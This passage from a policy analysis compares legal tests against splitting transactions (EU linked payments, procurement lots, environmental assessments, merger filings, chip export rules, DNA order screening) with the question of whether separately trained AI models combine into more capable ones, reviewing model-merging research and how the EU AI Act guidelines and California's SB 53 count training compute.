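Firms dislike how vague the test is. In the European Banking Federation's *EBF feedback on the AMLA Draft Regulatory Technical Standard on business relationships* (2026), banks complained of "significant legal and operational uncertainty" and asked for the criteria to be risk indicators instead of automatic triggers. The draft had already gone some way towards this, because meeting a criterion doesn't prove a link and a link can exist when no criterion applies. That makes the test fairer but its outcome harder to predict. AMLA sent its final version to the European Commission on October 1, 2026, and proposes that it apply six months after entering into force.

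Vagueness is easier to accept here than in the structuring cases because a mistake does the customer little harm. If a brother and sister change money for separate holidays and the clerk wrongly links them, they have to show their passports, but they don't lose the money.

### Contracts divided into lots

Public authorities in the EU generally have to invite bids from across the Union for contracts above a certain value, so an official who would prefer a local firm or less paperwork can gain by dividing a contract. Article 5 of Directive 2014/24/EU has both an intent test and an effect test. Under the intent test, an authority must not choose a method of valuing a purchase "with the intention of excluding it" from the rules. Under the effect test, it must not subdivide a purchase "with the effect of preventing it from falling within the scope" of the rules, unless it has objective reasons.

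The second sentence largely removes the need to prove what the official intended. Anyone challenging the division only has to show that it brought the parts under the threshold, and the authority then has to justify it. American structuring law, by contrast, requires the government to prove the depositor's purpose.

Under the article, an authority adds together all the lots of a proposed piece of work, or 12 months' worth of regular purchases, but it can leave out some small lots. If a town plans to buy €1 million of services, it can award lots of less than €80,000 each without an EU-wide tender, as long as these come to no more than 20% of the total. It could award three lots of €65,000 this way, but a fourth would bring the sum to €260,000, above the €200,000 limit. The directive in effect allows limited splitting so that authorities don't have to run a full tender for every minor job.

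The German municipality of Niedernhausen broke an earlier version of these rules when it renovated a public hall, the Autalhalle. *ECJ Decides on the Arbitrary Separation of Uniform Service Contracts* (2012), a note in a procurement law journal, reports that the municipality had split the architect's work into a series of separate contracts. The European Court of Justice ruled against Germany because the work was worth more than the threshold and the municipality had not invited bids from across Europe.

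The 2004 directive had no exception for objective reasons. Sanchez-Graells, in *No special rules for calculation of value thresholds*, warns that the new exception could produce a lot of litigation if governments argue for a broad reading, which courts should reject. He also thinks the directive's explanatory text leaves the exception little practical effect. An authority trying to evade the rules may gain more from the way they treat separate units. If ten schools each buy €50,000 of furniture through a central office, the town must count €500,000. If each school is independently responsible for its purchases, it may count only its own €50,000. This is sensible for schools that do run their own affairs, but it also benefits a town that makes its schools independent only on paper.

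### Many small projects on the same land

All the tests so far require some connection between the people involved, but EU environmental law can add up the acts of strangers. A 1985 directive requires an assessment before authorities approve projects likely to have significant effects on the environment, and lets governments set thresholds for some types of project. Ireland set thresholds of 50 hectares for extracting peat, 70 for planting forests and 100 for reclaiming land. The European Commission sued Ireland over these thresholds.

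The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999) in *Commission v Ireland* held that a government may not rely on size alone without ensuring that developers cannot defeat the directive by splitting projects. Ireland already had an aggregate test for forests that counted adjacent land the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. The Court found this insufficient because different developers could plant next to one another, each staying within 70 hectares, without anyone assessing the combined result.

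The evidence from the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare, shows how far this goes beyond evasion. A 1996 survey found 59 recently reclaimed sites there, covering 256 hectares in total:

256 ÷ 59 ≈ 4.3 hectares per site

The threshold was 100 hectares. The average site was far below that, and there is no sign that anyone was splitting projects to avoid it. Farmers had levelled the rock with bulldozers and sown grass, destroying archaeological remains. The Court held that the projects together were likely to have significant effects. Ireland objected that the Commission had not proved any actual abuse of the thresholds. The Court replied that the Commission didn't need to, because the defect was in the wording of the Irish rules and the directive was meant to prevent damage before it happened.

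In another of the Commission's examples, work on a bog at Clonfinane began in 1994 on less than 50 hectares, so it needed no assessment. By the time anyone asked whether it needed one, in 1996, the work covered more than 50 hectares. If officials check a threshold only at the start, they will miss projects that later grow past it.

The ruling sets out what governments' rules must achieve, but not how to add projects together. It sets no distance or period within which projects count together. It also doesn't settle who should pay for studying the combined harm. Suppose that ten neighbours each want to clear 10 hectares, and that serious damage begins once they have cleared 60 in total. The first six go ahead freely, and the seventh has to fund a study of harm that the others mostly caused. If everyone must pay from the start, the cost may stop activity that does little damage. Ireland made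 this argument about people who cut a little turf for their own fires, and it was fair in their case. Governments can reduce the problem by setting lower thresholds in sensitive places, as the Court suggested, instead of adding up every small job in the country.

The test also applies only to things that count as projects. The Court accepted that subsidies had caused sheep farming to grow without restraint, which might harm the land. But the Commission had not shown that grazing sheep was a "project", so there were no projects to add together.

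### Mergers arranged to avoid a filing

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act generally requires companies to notify the government before a merger or acquisition worth more than about $134 million (the 2026 figure), and then to wait while officials consider its effect on competition. The Act counts what the buyer will hold after the deal, so buying shares in small batches is not enough to avoid filing.

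The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), usually called Rule 801.90, covers such arrangements. If the parties use a transaction or device "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply", officials must disregard it and apply the Act to the substance of the deal. Like the structuring test, this one starts with intent, but its main consequence is that the companies must still file as they would have without the device. They can face civil penalties if they don't.

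The best-known case is Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical equipment business in 2016. Toshiba badly needed the money before its financial year ended in March, and a filing would have meant waiting. The companies put the voting shares in a new company, which paid less than $1,000 for them, while Canon paid about $6.1 billion for an option to acquire them later. Canon did notify the authorities before using the option, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act with the Justice Department, maintains that an arrangement that only delays a filing also breaks the rule. The companies settled in 2019 for $2.5 million each. Each payment was less than 0.1% of the price, which is probably too little to deter other companies.

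To judge purpose, the FTC considers whether the parties had reasons other than avoidance, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The FTC Explains How It Determines Whether a Transaction Is Structured*. Large companies with good lawyers can usually find such a reason. Officials' views of particular arrangements also change. Suppose a company worth $150 million pays its owners a $20 million special dividend just before a sale, so the buyer pays $130 million, which is under the threshold. In 2003 FTC staff advised that such dividends could never be avoidance devices, but the FTC has since withdrawn that advice. Owners often have ordinary reasons for taking cash out before a sale, so whether the dividend is lawful may now depend on the seller's reasons for paying it.

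A more recent dispute involves a deal that may not count as an acquisition. Nvidia took a nonexclusive licence to the technology of Groq, which makes AI chips, and agreed to hire its key employees. Nobody filed, apparently because Nvidia did not buy the company. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia in March 2026 to suggest that the deal might have broken Rule 801.90. Their letter is only an accusation. The senators have a better case if Nvidia wanted Groq out of the market. If it wanted only the technology and the staff, the deal's form matches its substance, and there is nothing to disregard under Rule 801.90.

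### A measure that splitting does not change

US export controls on AI chips deal with splitting by a different route. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that passed two thresholds, one for computing performance and one for the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection threshold and relied on performance. But then a buyer could replace a few restricted chips with a larger number of small ones, so it added a measure called performance density:

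Total performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Performance density = total performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

In its strictest category, the 2023 rule covered any chip with a total performance of at least 4,800. It also covered chips with as little as 1,600 if their density was at least 5.92. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a chip of 826 square millimetres:

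312 × 16 = 4,992

4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.04

Suppose a manufacturer cuts this design into two equal chips. Each has a total performance of only 2,496, but its area is also halved, so its density is still 6.04 and the rule still covers it. Because officials measure density, which stays the same when a product is divided, they don't have to add chips together or find out who bought them, over what period or why.

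The rule does not cover chips that score below 1,600, however dense they are. An A100 cut into four would therefore escape it, because each piece would score 1,248. Some lower limit is hard to avoid, since without one the rule could reach small chips that nobody uses in data centres. Designers can also reduce a chip's density. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a total performance of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2 in the rule's second category. It was still good for running finished models, partly because of its fast memory, which the rule did not count. In April 2025 the government required a licence for it anyway.

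### Orders that no single supplier can see

Companies that make DNA to order can check who a customer is and compare the order against lists of dangerous organisms. A supplier can also compare an order with the same customer's earlier ones, but it can't see what the customer has ordered from a competitor. The same gap lets someone split cash among three unrelated banks, though missing a dangerous DNA order could do far more harm than missing a bank report on a dairy farm. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that nearly all the suppliers they tested had filled orders that good screening would have stopped.

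US policy is unsettled. A 2024 White House framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they had still not published a replacement in early 2026, so screening remained largely voluntary. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening compulsory, a month after the European Commission proposed the same for the EU.

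Compulsory screening alone would not deal with divided orders, because every supplier could follow the rules and still see only its own part. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 came closer to solving this by calling for a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. Suppliers have commercial reasons to hesitate, since their order books can reveal what a drug company is working on. A shared record would also need to be kept secure, because the combined orders could reveal more than each supplier's records do separately.

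### The tests side by side

The table compares the tests in the rules and cases above. The details for linked transactions come from the February 2026 draft.

| Test | What is added | Whose acts | Over what period | Does purpose matter? | Who must notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step transactions (US tax) | Steps towards one result | Everyone who takes part in the plan | No fixed limit | The end-result test looks for a plan to complete the whole; none of the three requires a motive to avoid tax | The IRS, and then a court |
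| Linked transactions (EU) | Payments | One customer, or several who seem connected | A rolling month for currency exchange and money transfers; otherwise a short period that suits the business | No | The firm that handles the payments |
| Public contracts (EU) | The value of lots or repeat purchases | One authority, or one independent unit of it | The whole piece of work, or 12 months for regular purchases | Not for subdividing, where the effect is enough unless the authority has objective reasons | The authority that is buying |
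| Environmental assessment (EU) | Effects on the environment | All developers, even strangers | Not fixed | No | National governments and their planning authorities |
| Merger filings (US) | The parts of a deal, judged by its substance | Buyer and seller | Not fixed | Yes | The companies, and then the FTC and Justice Department |
| Chip performance density (US) | Nothing, because dividing a chip leaves its density the same | Does not apply | Does not apply | No | The manufacturer or exporter |
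| DNA orders | Orders that belong together | One customer, but across suppliers only if they share records | Not settled | Not settled | Each supplier, for its own orders |

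## Do separately released AI models add up to a more capable one?

Cash deposits always add up the same way, but AI models may not. Suppose one open-weight model is good at coding and another at chemistry. Someone who combines them might get a model that is worse at both, because the two interfere. The combined model might instead code as well as the first and do chemistry as well as the second. Or it might solve problems that neither original model could, such as writing a program to simulate a reaction.

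Anyone can make two models coexist by keeping both on one computer and choosing between them, so coexistence alone is not very alarming. For a compute threshold, the relevant comparison is with a single model trained with the total compute. A developer loses nothing by splitting if the combination can match that model, but if the combination is much weaker, splitting has removed some of the risk the threshold was meant to address.

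### Averaging the weights

Model merging usually starts from a base model that several people have fine-tuned, meaning that they have trained it a little further for their own purposes. For each fine-tuned model, the software subtracts the base model's weights, which leaves the changes that the extra training made. It averages these changes and adds the result back to the base. If a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.56 in the coding model and 0.48 in the chemistry model, the merged weight is:

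0.50 + (0.06 − 0.02) ÷ 2 = 0.52

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) explain in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* that models with a shared training history tend to have weights close enough that averaging them also produces a model that performs well. Models with different starting points can do the same job with their internal parts in a different order, so averaging them position by position can combine parts that do different things. Researchers can try to match up the parts first, but they can't average models of different shapes.

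Hitit and colleagues took four base models and 12 public fine-tuned versions of each, merged them in groups of 2 to 12 using six methods, and tested the results on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Only the oldest and simplest method reliably helped. When it was used to merge all 12 versions, the merged model beat the base model by about 1% on average. The gain is small, but most of the 12 versions were individually worse than their base, so merging did recover some performance. Two newer methods did worse the more models they merged.

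A merged model's average score can also hide the loss of a particular skill. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged 25 random groups of eight specialised models and tested how well each model's skill survived. In two-thirds of the groups, the worst-affected task lost more than 30% of its score, and in only one group did every task stay within 10% of its original score. The choice of tasks mattered far more than the choice of merging method. When they merged eight versions of the model Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell only from 89.9% to 88.1%, but accuracy at working out what a pronoun refers to fell from 78.9% to 19.7%.

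Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) tested whether choosing the parts carefully gives better results in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*. They collected 958 adapters (small sets of extra weights) that users had uploaded for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and merged them for 62 tasks, using 100 examples of each task to choose adapters and tune the mix. The merges beat the base model but were little better than one new adapter trained on the same 100 examples. Adding uploaded adapters to the new one helped slightly, but adapters filled with random numbers helped about as much, so most of the benefit can't have come from anything the uploaded adapters had learned. Skills did transfer when the researchers trained closely related adapters for the purpose.

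*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) describes software that can also search for a good way to merge models. Each recipe sets how much of each model to use in each layer, or the order in which to run layers from different models. The software tests many recipes, keeps the best and varies them to make the next batch. One merge joined a Japanese-language model to two maths models, and the result solved maths problems in Japanese better than any of the three. The testing takes a lot of computation, as *Model Merging* (2026) points out, though far less than training a large model.

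In *MoCo*, Feng, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran a related search on three specialised models. The resulting model scored 76% on a coding test, against 55% for the best of the three and 68% for two simpler merges. Some of that gain probably came from fitting the test, since the search chose weights by their scores on similar questions. Still, such a large gain is hard to reconcile with the view that merging only dilutes each model's abilities.

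### Joining specialists under a router

Averaging goes wrong when two models need different values for the same weight. The alternative is to keep both values and learn when to use each. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues at Meta (2024) introduced an influential way of doing this in *Branch-Train-MiX*. They copied a seed model several times and trained each copy on a different subject, with little communication between the computers involved. They then placed one type of layer from each copy side by side as "experts" and averaged the remaining weights. A final round of training taught a router, a small extra component, which experts to use for each token (a word or part of a word).

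Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed the need for that final round, so that organisations could contribute without showing each other their data. Every contributor starts from the same public model and trains one new expert alongside a frozen copy of the original. This keeps each expert compatible with the public model, and therefore with the others. The researchers combined a public model with experts in maths, code and educational text and averaged the scores on 24 tasks:

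| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Best single specialist (maths) | 42.5 |
| Specialists merged by plain averaging | 39.6 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| One model trained on all the data together, same compute | 46.3 |
| One model trained on all the data together, twice the compute | 51.5 |

At equal compute, the separately trained experts did slightly better than the single model, which could process only half as much data. But the method depends on training that makes the experts compatible. When the researchers left that training out, the score was 38.8, barely above the public model's.

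Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, applied the approach to the later stages of training, where developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. They started from one model with 7 billion parameters and trained specialists in maths, code, the use of software tools, and safety, which here means refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. They also trained ordinary models for the same four fields and averaged their weights.

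| Skill | Starting model | Specialist in that skill | Specialists under a router | Ordinary models averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 23.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 0.3 |
| Code | 11.8 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 0.4 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 46.4 | 45.6 | 19.7 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 9.1 |

With the router, the combined model kept all four skills almost intact, while plain averaging produced a model that hardly worked. The averaged models had diverged a lot in training. With lighter training, averaging did much better, though still worse than the router. Across a wider set of seven categories, the routed model scored 49.1, compared with 50.5 for a single model that the researchers retrained from an earlier stage on all the data.

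*KALAVAI* (Kumaresan, 2026) made a closer comparison at equal training compute, but with very small models. Three specialists in code, science and fiction each trained for 2,000 steps, and a single model trained for 6,000 steps on a mixture of all three subjects. The joined specialists' prediction error was 0.47% lower than the single model's at 410 million parameters and 0.34% lower at a billion, which is close to a tie. But the joined version runs all three specialists on every token, which triples the compute needed to run it, and a larger single model trained for 6,000 steps beat both. Routers can also fail. In one of three runs with specialists in different languages, the router sent Yoruba text to the Tamil specialist, and the combined model remained almost as bad at Yoruba as the base model.

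A developer who plans ahead can therefore divide some training several ways and lose little capability. But these experiments divided only the last part of training. Each FlexOlmo expert trained on 50 billion tokens of its own, after a trillion tokens that all the experts shared.

This also affects how to add up compute. In the earlier example of three models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, suppose that 8 × 10^24 of each figure went into a base that all three share. The total is then much less than 2.7 × 10^25, because the developer trained the base only once:

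8 × 10^24 + 3 × (1 × 10^24) = 1.1 × 10^25

So the models that combine best are also the ones for which a simple sum exaggerates most.

None of these experiments took several large models that different companies had trained from scratch and compared them with one model trained on the companies' combined compute. Models from different companies usually differ in shape or vocabulary, so averaging them or joining them under this kind of router would take considerable further work.

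### Leaving the models separate

People can also use a program, called a coordinator, to pass work among models without changing them. The coordinator either picks one model to answer a request or divides the request into subtasks. It sends each subtask to a model with instructions, selects which earlier answers that model sees, and returns the final result. In *TRINITY* (2025), for example, a coordinator with only about 0.6 billion parameters assigns the chosen model the role of thinker, worker or verifier. The models can have any architecture, and the coordinator doesn't need access to their weights, so this also works with private models over the internet.

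Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coordinator that outperformed every model it called on. Sakana AI described a commercial version in its *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026). The company's stronger system, Fugu-Ultra, plans up to five steps for a pool of models that includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It beat the best of those three on seven of 11 benchmarks, tied on one and lost on three. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, it scored 73.7% against 69.2% for the best single model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, it led by only 50.0% to 49.8%.

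A system that consults several models also does more computation per question, and that alone can improve the answers. Anyone can ask one model the same question five times and take the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies to account for this. In one of them, averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a plain vote among five answers 74.7%. Across the nine studies, a team had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these its advantage disappeared against repeated sampling.

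*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by giving one agent and a chain of agents the same budget of thinking tokens. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55% alone and 51% as a chain on questions that take several steps. With a budget of 100, the chain scored 46% and the single agent 33%, but the chain also wrote almost four times as many words outside the thinking budget.

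The evidence is mixed. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared four methods at matched compute and found that well-tuned teams used it better than a single agent. However, switching to a larger model could be better still, and cheaper. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that teams add less when a single agent is already good at the task.

Much of this research concerns teams of identical models, which may be why the gains are so fragile. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) found that one model playing every role does about as well as a team of its copies, but cannot replace a team of different models. Feng and colleagues tested the value of variety by varying how many models in a pool of eight were distinct: one model repeated eight times, two repeated four times each, and so on. Scores rose with the number of distinct models.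 This is better evidence than Sakana AI's that different models contribute something, because the team size stayed the same.

Feng and colleagues also found that three specialised models, when combined, solved an average of 18.5% of the problems that none of them had solved alone. Some of these successes were probably luck, since a model that fails a question once may get it right on another attempt. But the result is the most direct evidence that combined models can do things the individual models can't.

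### Why a release is not like a deposit

A third deposit of $9,000 adds $9,000 to the total, whatever came before it. The specialists that Morrison and colleagues trained behave quite differently. On its own, each one raised the starting model's overall score of 31.3 by the following amounts:

Maths 8.0 + code 7.5 + tool use 5.9 + safety 4.3 = 25.7 points

All four together raised it by 17.8 points. The individual gains overlap, partly because the maths and code specialists each lifted the safety score from 51 to about 75, and a combined model can gain that increase only once. The code specialist therefore added 7.5 points to the starting model alone, but 3.4 points to a model that already included the maths specialist.

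When similar models are merged, each additional one tends to add less. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the gains from merging fall off roughly as 1/k, where k is the number of models. If the merged model's remaining room for improvement shrinks in this way, adding a second model removes half of it, and adding a tenth removes about 1% of the original amount. A developer who publishes the tenth model could fairly say that it made almost no difference, and so could the developers of the eleventh and twelfth.

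But a model can also be more useful in combination than alone, as the maths models were when joined to a Japanese one. Statisticians can find an upper limit on the total privacy loss from several releases by adding up the individual losses. Nobody has a comparable limit for capabilities, so adding up models' separate scores may overestimate or underestimate their combined capability. These experiments also measure general skills, and dangerous ones may combine differently.

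AI models also differ from cash in that the person who combines the parts may never have met the people who made them. The people who uploaded those 958 adapters had no common plan, and most had probably never heard of each other. Merging strangers' models has worked poorly, which is somewhat reassuring. The combinations that come close to a single jointly trained model mostly rely on a shared starting point and matching shapes, and often on training that prepares the parts to fit together. A developer who publishes specialists with all these features has probably thought about combining them, but that is not evidence of evasion, since FlexOlmo has the same features to protect data privacy.

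Coordinators are an exception, because they get useful work out of models that weren't designed to work together. They can also use private models, so a rule that counted only open-weight releases would miss many of the strongest combinations. The developer of a private model can at least cut off a customer who misuses it, unlike the developer of an open-weight model.

Because nobody can recall published weights, there is also no natural point at which to stop counting releases together. Morrison and colleagues added their specialists one at a time, and the maths score stayed within about two points as they added the others. A specialist published next year could likewise join a set from this year, provided that it started from the same base. The combined capability can grow even without a new release, because a better method of combining models also works on old ones. A developer's conclusion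 that three models did not amount to much together could therefore be correct on the day of release and wrong two years later.

Old models matter less as better ones appear, and a specialist model from 2024 would add little to most systems built today. A regulator could use this to justify leaving models more than a few years old out of the count, but the choice of cut-off would depend on a forecast of how fast models improve. Even with a sensible cut-off, a developer whose third release would take the total over the threshold can withhold that model but can't take back the first two.

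## Which AI rules already count separate models or modifications together?

The European Union already adds together the compute from some AI training. If a developer keeps training a model after releasing it, the extra compute counts towards the same 10^25 FLOP threshold, and a merged model's total includes the compute used for each of the models merged into it. But neither the EU nor the American states with similar laws count models together when a developer trains and releases them separately, which is the case most like splitting cash into three deposits of $9,000.

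The EU AI Act gives little detail on how to count a model's "cumulative" training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what the Commission thinks that total includes. They don't bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces this part of the Act and says it will follow them. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to July 2026, but the contents it describes match the 2025 text, so the date is probably a mistake rather than the date of a revision.

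### When several models count as one

Developers often make one model from another by merging weights, storing them less precisely to save memory, or training a small model to imitate a large one (distillation). In paragraph 23 of the guidelines, the European Commission acknowledges that this makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, so it reads "model" broadly. A model's life starts with its large pre-training run, which gives it general abilities. Everything the provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) later does to it, before or after release, belongs to the same model, as does work others do on the provider's behalf.

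According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a provider's own modification could create a new model under an earlier draft but not under the final text. The change makes splitting harder, because a developer can't restart the count by giving an update a new name.

It may also cover a family of specialists. In the earlier example, three specialists shared a base, and each took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, including the base. If all three count as one model, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the strictest duties apply. Paragraph 23 seems to favour this reading, since it says that later development does not create new models. The developer could reply that paragraph 119 tells providers to count the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and that the chemistry training contributed nothing to the coding specialist. The guidelines contain no example of a model that branches, so the question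 is open. It matters because specialists combine best when they share a base.

If the developer instead pre-trains three models from scratch with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, the guidelines treat them as three separate models and do not add their compute together. This holds whether the developer planned three models all along or divided one project to stay below the threshold.

### What goes into the total

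To check a model against the threshold, a provider must count nearly all the compute that improved it. This includes the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data (training text written by a model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. Under paragraph 121, a developer that merges several sets of weights, or starts training from existing weights, must include the compute that produced them.

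Paragraph 122 lists compute that providers may leave out of the count, such as that used for safety testing and for failed experiments whose only benefit was what staff learned. Providers may also leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access, because that data may be indistinguishable from other public text. In distillation, they may leave out the compute used to train the parent models.

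The last exclusion can greatly reduce the total. Suppose a developer wants to combine the abilities of three models, each trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Merging the weights gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer instead trains a new model to imitate the three, using 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate their answers and train on them, the total is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission gives no reason for the difference. One may be that a developer who distils another company's model often can't find out how much compute went into it, but that doesn't explain why the exclusion also covers a developer's own models.

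The count applies to models, so it also misses combinations that leave the models separate. A coordinator that uses ten models does not merge their weights, and the guidelines have no rule for adding the ten together.

Even the total for a single model is approximate. Providers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, so a developer who honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25. Unlike a bank, which can count cash to the dollar, a developer who aims just below the AI threshold may not know which side of it the model is on.

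### When someone else changes the model

Paragraphs 62 to 67 set a different test for downstream modifiers. Someone who changes another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change. It chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed limit would have treated modifiers differently depending on the size of the original model.

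Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original figure must use a substitute. For a systemic-risk model, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, the level at which the Commission normally starts to regard a model as general-purpose. If such a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a modifier who knows this may add 3 × 10^24 before meeting the indicator. A modifier who has to use the substitute may add only 3.3 × 10^22, which is 90 times less. A model is therefore legally riskier to build on when its developer discloses little about its training.

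A modifier who becomes a provider usually has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, because the Commission thinks the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how so large a change would affect the risk.

### Three models merged into one

Suppose a developer trains three models from scratch with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each. Separately, they are well below the threshold. If the developer merges them, paragraph 121 gives:

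3 × (4 × 10^24) = 1.2 × 10^25

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the merged model will pass 10^25. It may argue in the notification that the model is not among the most advanced and so doesn't belong in the strictest category. The developer would often be right, because models that share no training usually merge badly.

Now suppose that the three share a base that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and each had another 1 × 10^24 of its own. The guidelines don't say how to treat shared training, but it makes sense to count the base once:

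3 × 10^24 + 3 × (1 × 10^24) = 6 × 10^24

This merger is more likely to work, and it stays below the threshold.

The law is less clear if a stranger downloads the three unrelated models and merges them. Averaging three models with 100 billion weights each takes roughly 3 × 10^11 operations. The one-third indicator for a model of this size is about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, some four trillion times more, so the indicator alone would not make the stranger a provider.

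The Commission could fall back on the underlying standard, since a model that gained the ability to do chemistry as well as write code might have changed significantly. It could also argue that the modification "used" the 8 × 10^24 FLOP behind the two added models, because paragraph 121 counts that compute in the merged model's total. That would stretch the text, which refers to the compute used for the modification. If both arguments fail, nobody has a provider's duties for the merged model, even though it is above the threshold. Each original developer released a model below the threshold, and the stranger who merged them used almost no compute. Someone who merges the models for private use falls outside these rules anyway, because they apply to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

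### Five changes by five people

Small modifications can also build up along a chain. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A second company adds 30% to the compute and releases the result, a third adds 30% to that, and so on until five different companies have modified it:

3 × 10^24 × 1.3^5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

The final model is above the threshold, although each company added less than a third to the model it received. If one company had done all five rounds, paragraph 23 would have treated them as work on a single model, and the company would have had to notify the Commission. With five companies, it is hard to say which one has to notify. The fifth could be the provider under the general standard if taking a model past the threshold counts as a significant change in its systemic risk, but the guidelines don't say that it does.

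The answer also depends on what "original model" means. If it means the model that each company received, no company meets the indicator. If it means the first model in the chain, the limit stays at 1 × 10^24 FLOP for everyone, and the second modifier, who adds 1.17 × 10^24, would exceed it. This reading is stricter, but companies could still pass the threshold together if each added at most 1 × 10^24. It would take eight of them instead of five.

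This resembles the land clearance in the Burren, where small projects together did serious damage without any sign of evasion. The comparison supports counting the modifications in a chain together, but the AI case is less urgent for now. The fifth modification alone would cost about $1.8 million at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used. The European Commission believes that few modifications currently come near the one-third threshold, and it describes the test as mainly meant for the future.

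### Why an open developer might stay below

Crossing the threshold can add more duties for developers who publish their weights than for those who don't. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and makes no money from access to it, need not write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. If the provider is based outside the EU, it also need not appoint a representative there. These exemptions end if the model poses systemic risk. The provider must then meet all the ordinary duties as well as the extra ones, which the European Commission lists as evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft, though it is unclear what the last would mean once anyone can download the weights.

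So an open developer who goes from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP takes on more new duties at once than a closed developer does. This gives open developers a reason to train several smaller models, although it doesn't show that any have done so. A developer might also stay below the threshold because smaller models are cheaper to train and easier for users to run.

The threshold is also less rigid than the one for cash, because the Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission says in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. It could therefore designate a very capable merged model regardless of its compute. But designation applies to one model at a time, so the Commission would have to find the merged model and identify its provider, and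 it couldn't use this power to treat three modest releases as one.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, regulates "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model, so, as in the EU, a developer can't restart the count with each version. The law does not mention merging. If a developer merged three models of 4 × 10^25 operations each, a court would have to decide whether that was a material modification and, if so, whether to count all three or only one.

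SB 53 is clearer than the EU guidelines about how to treat unrelated developers who build on each other's models. A person is a frontier developer only if that person used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to pass the threshold. Someone who averages the weights of three downloaded models has not used that much, and neither has the last company in a chain of small modifications.

The law adds together the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, but not their models. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A rich company therefore can't avoid these duties by moving its AI laboratory into a small subsidiary. But if two of its subsidiaries each train a separate model with 6 × 10^25 operations,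 neither has a frontier model, because the law doesn't add the two models' operations together.

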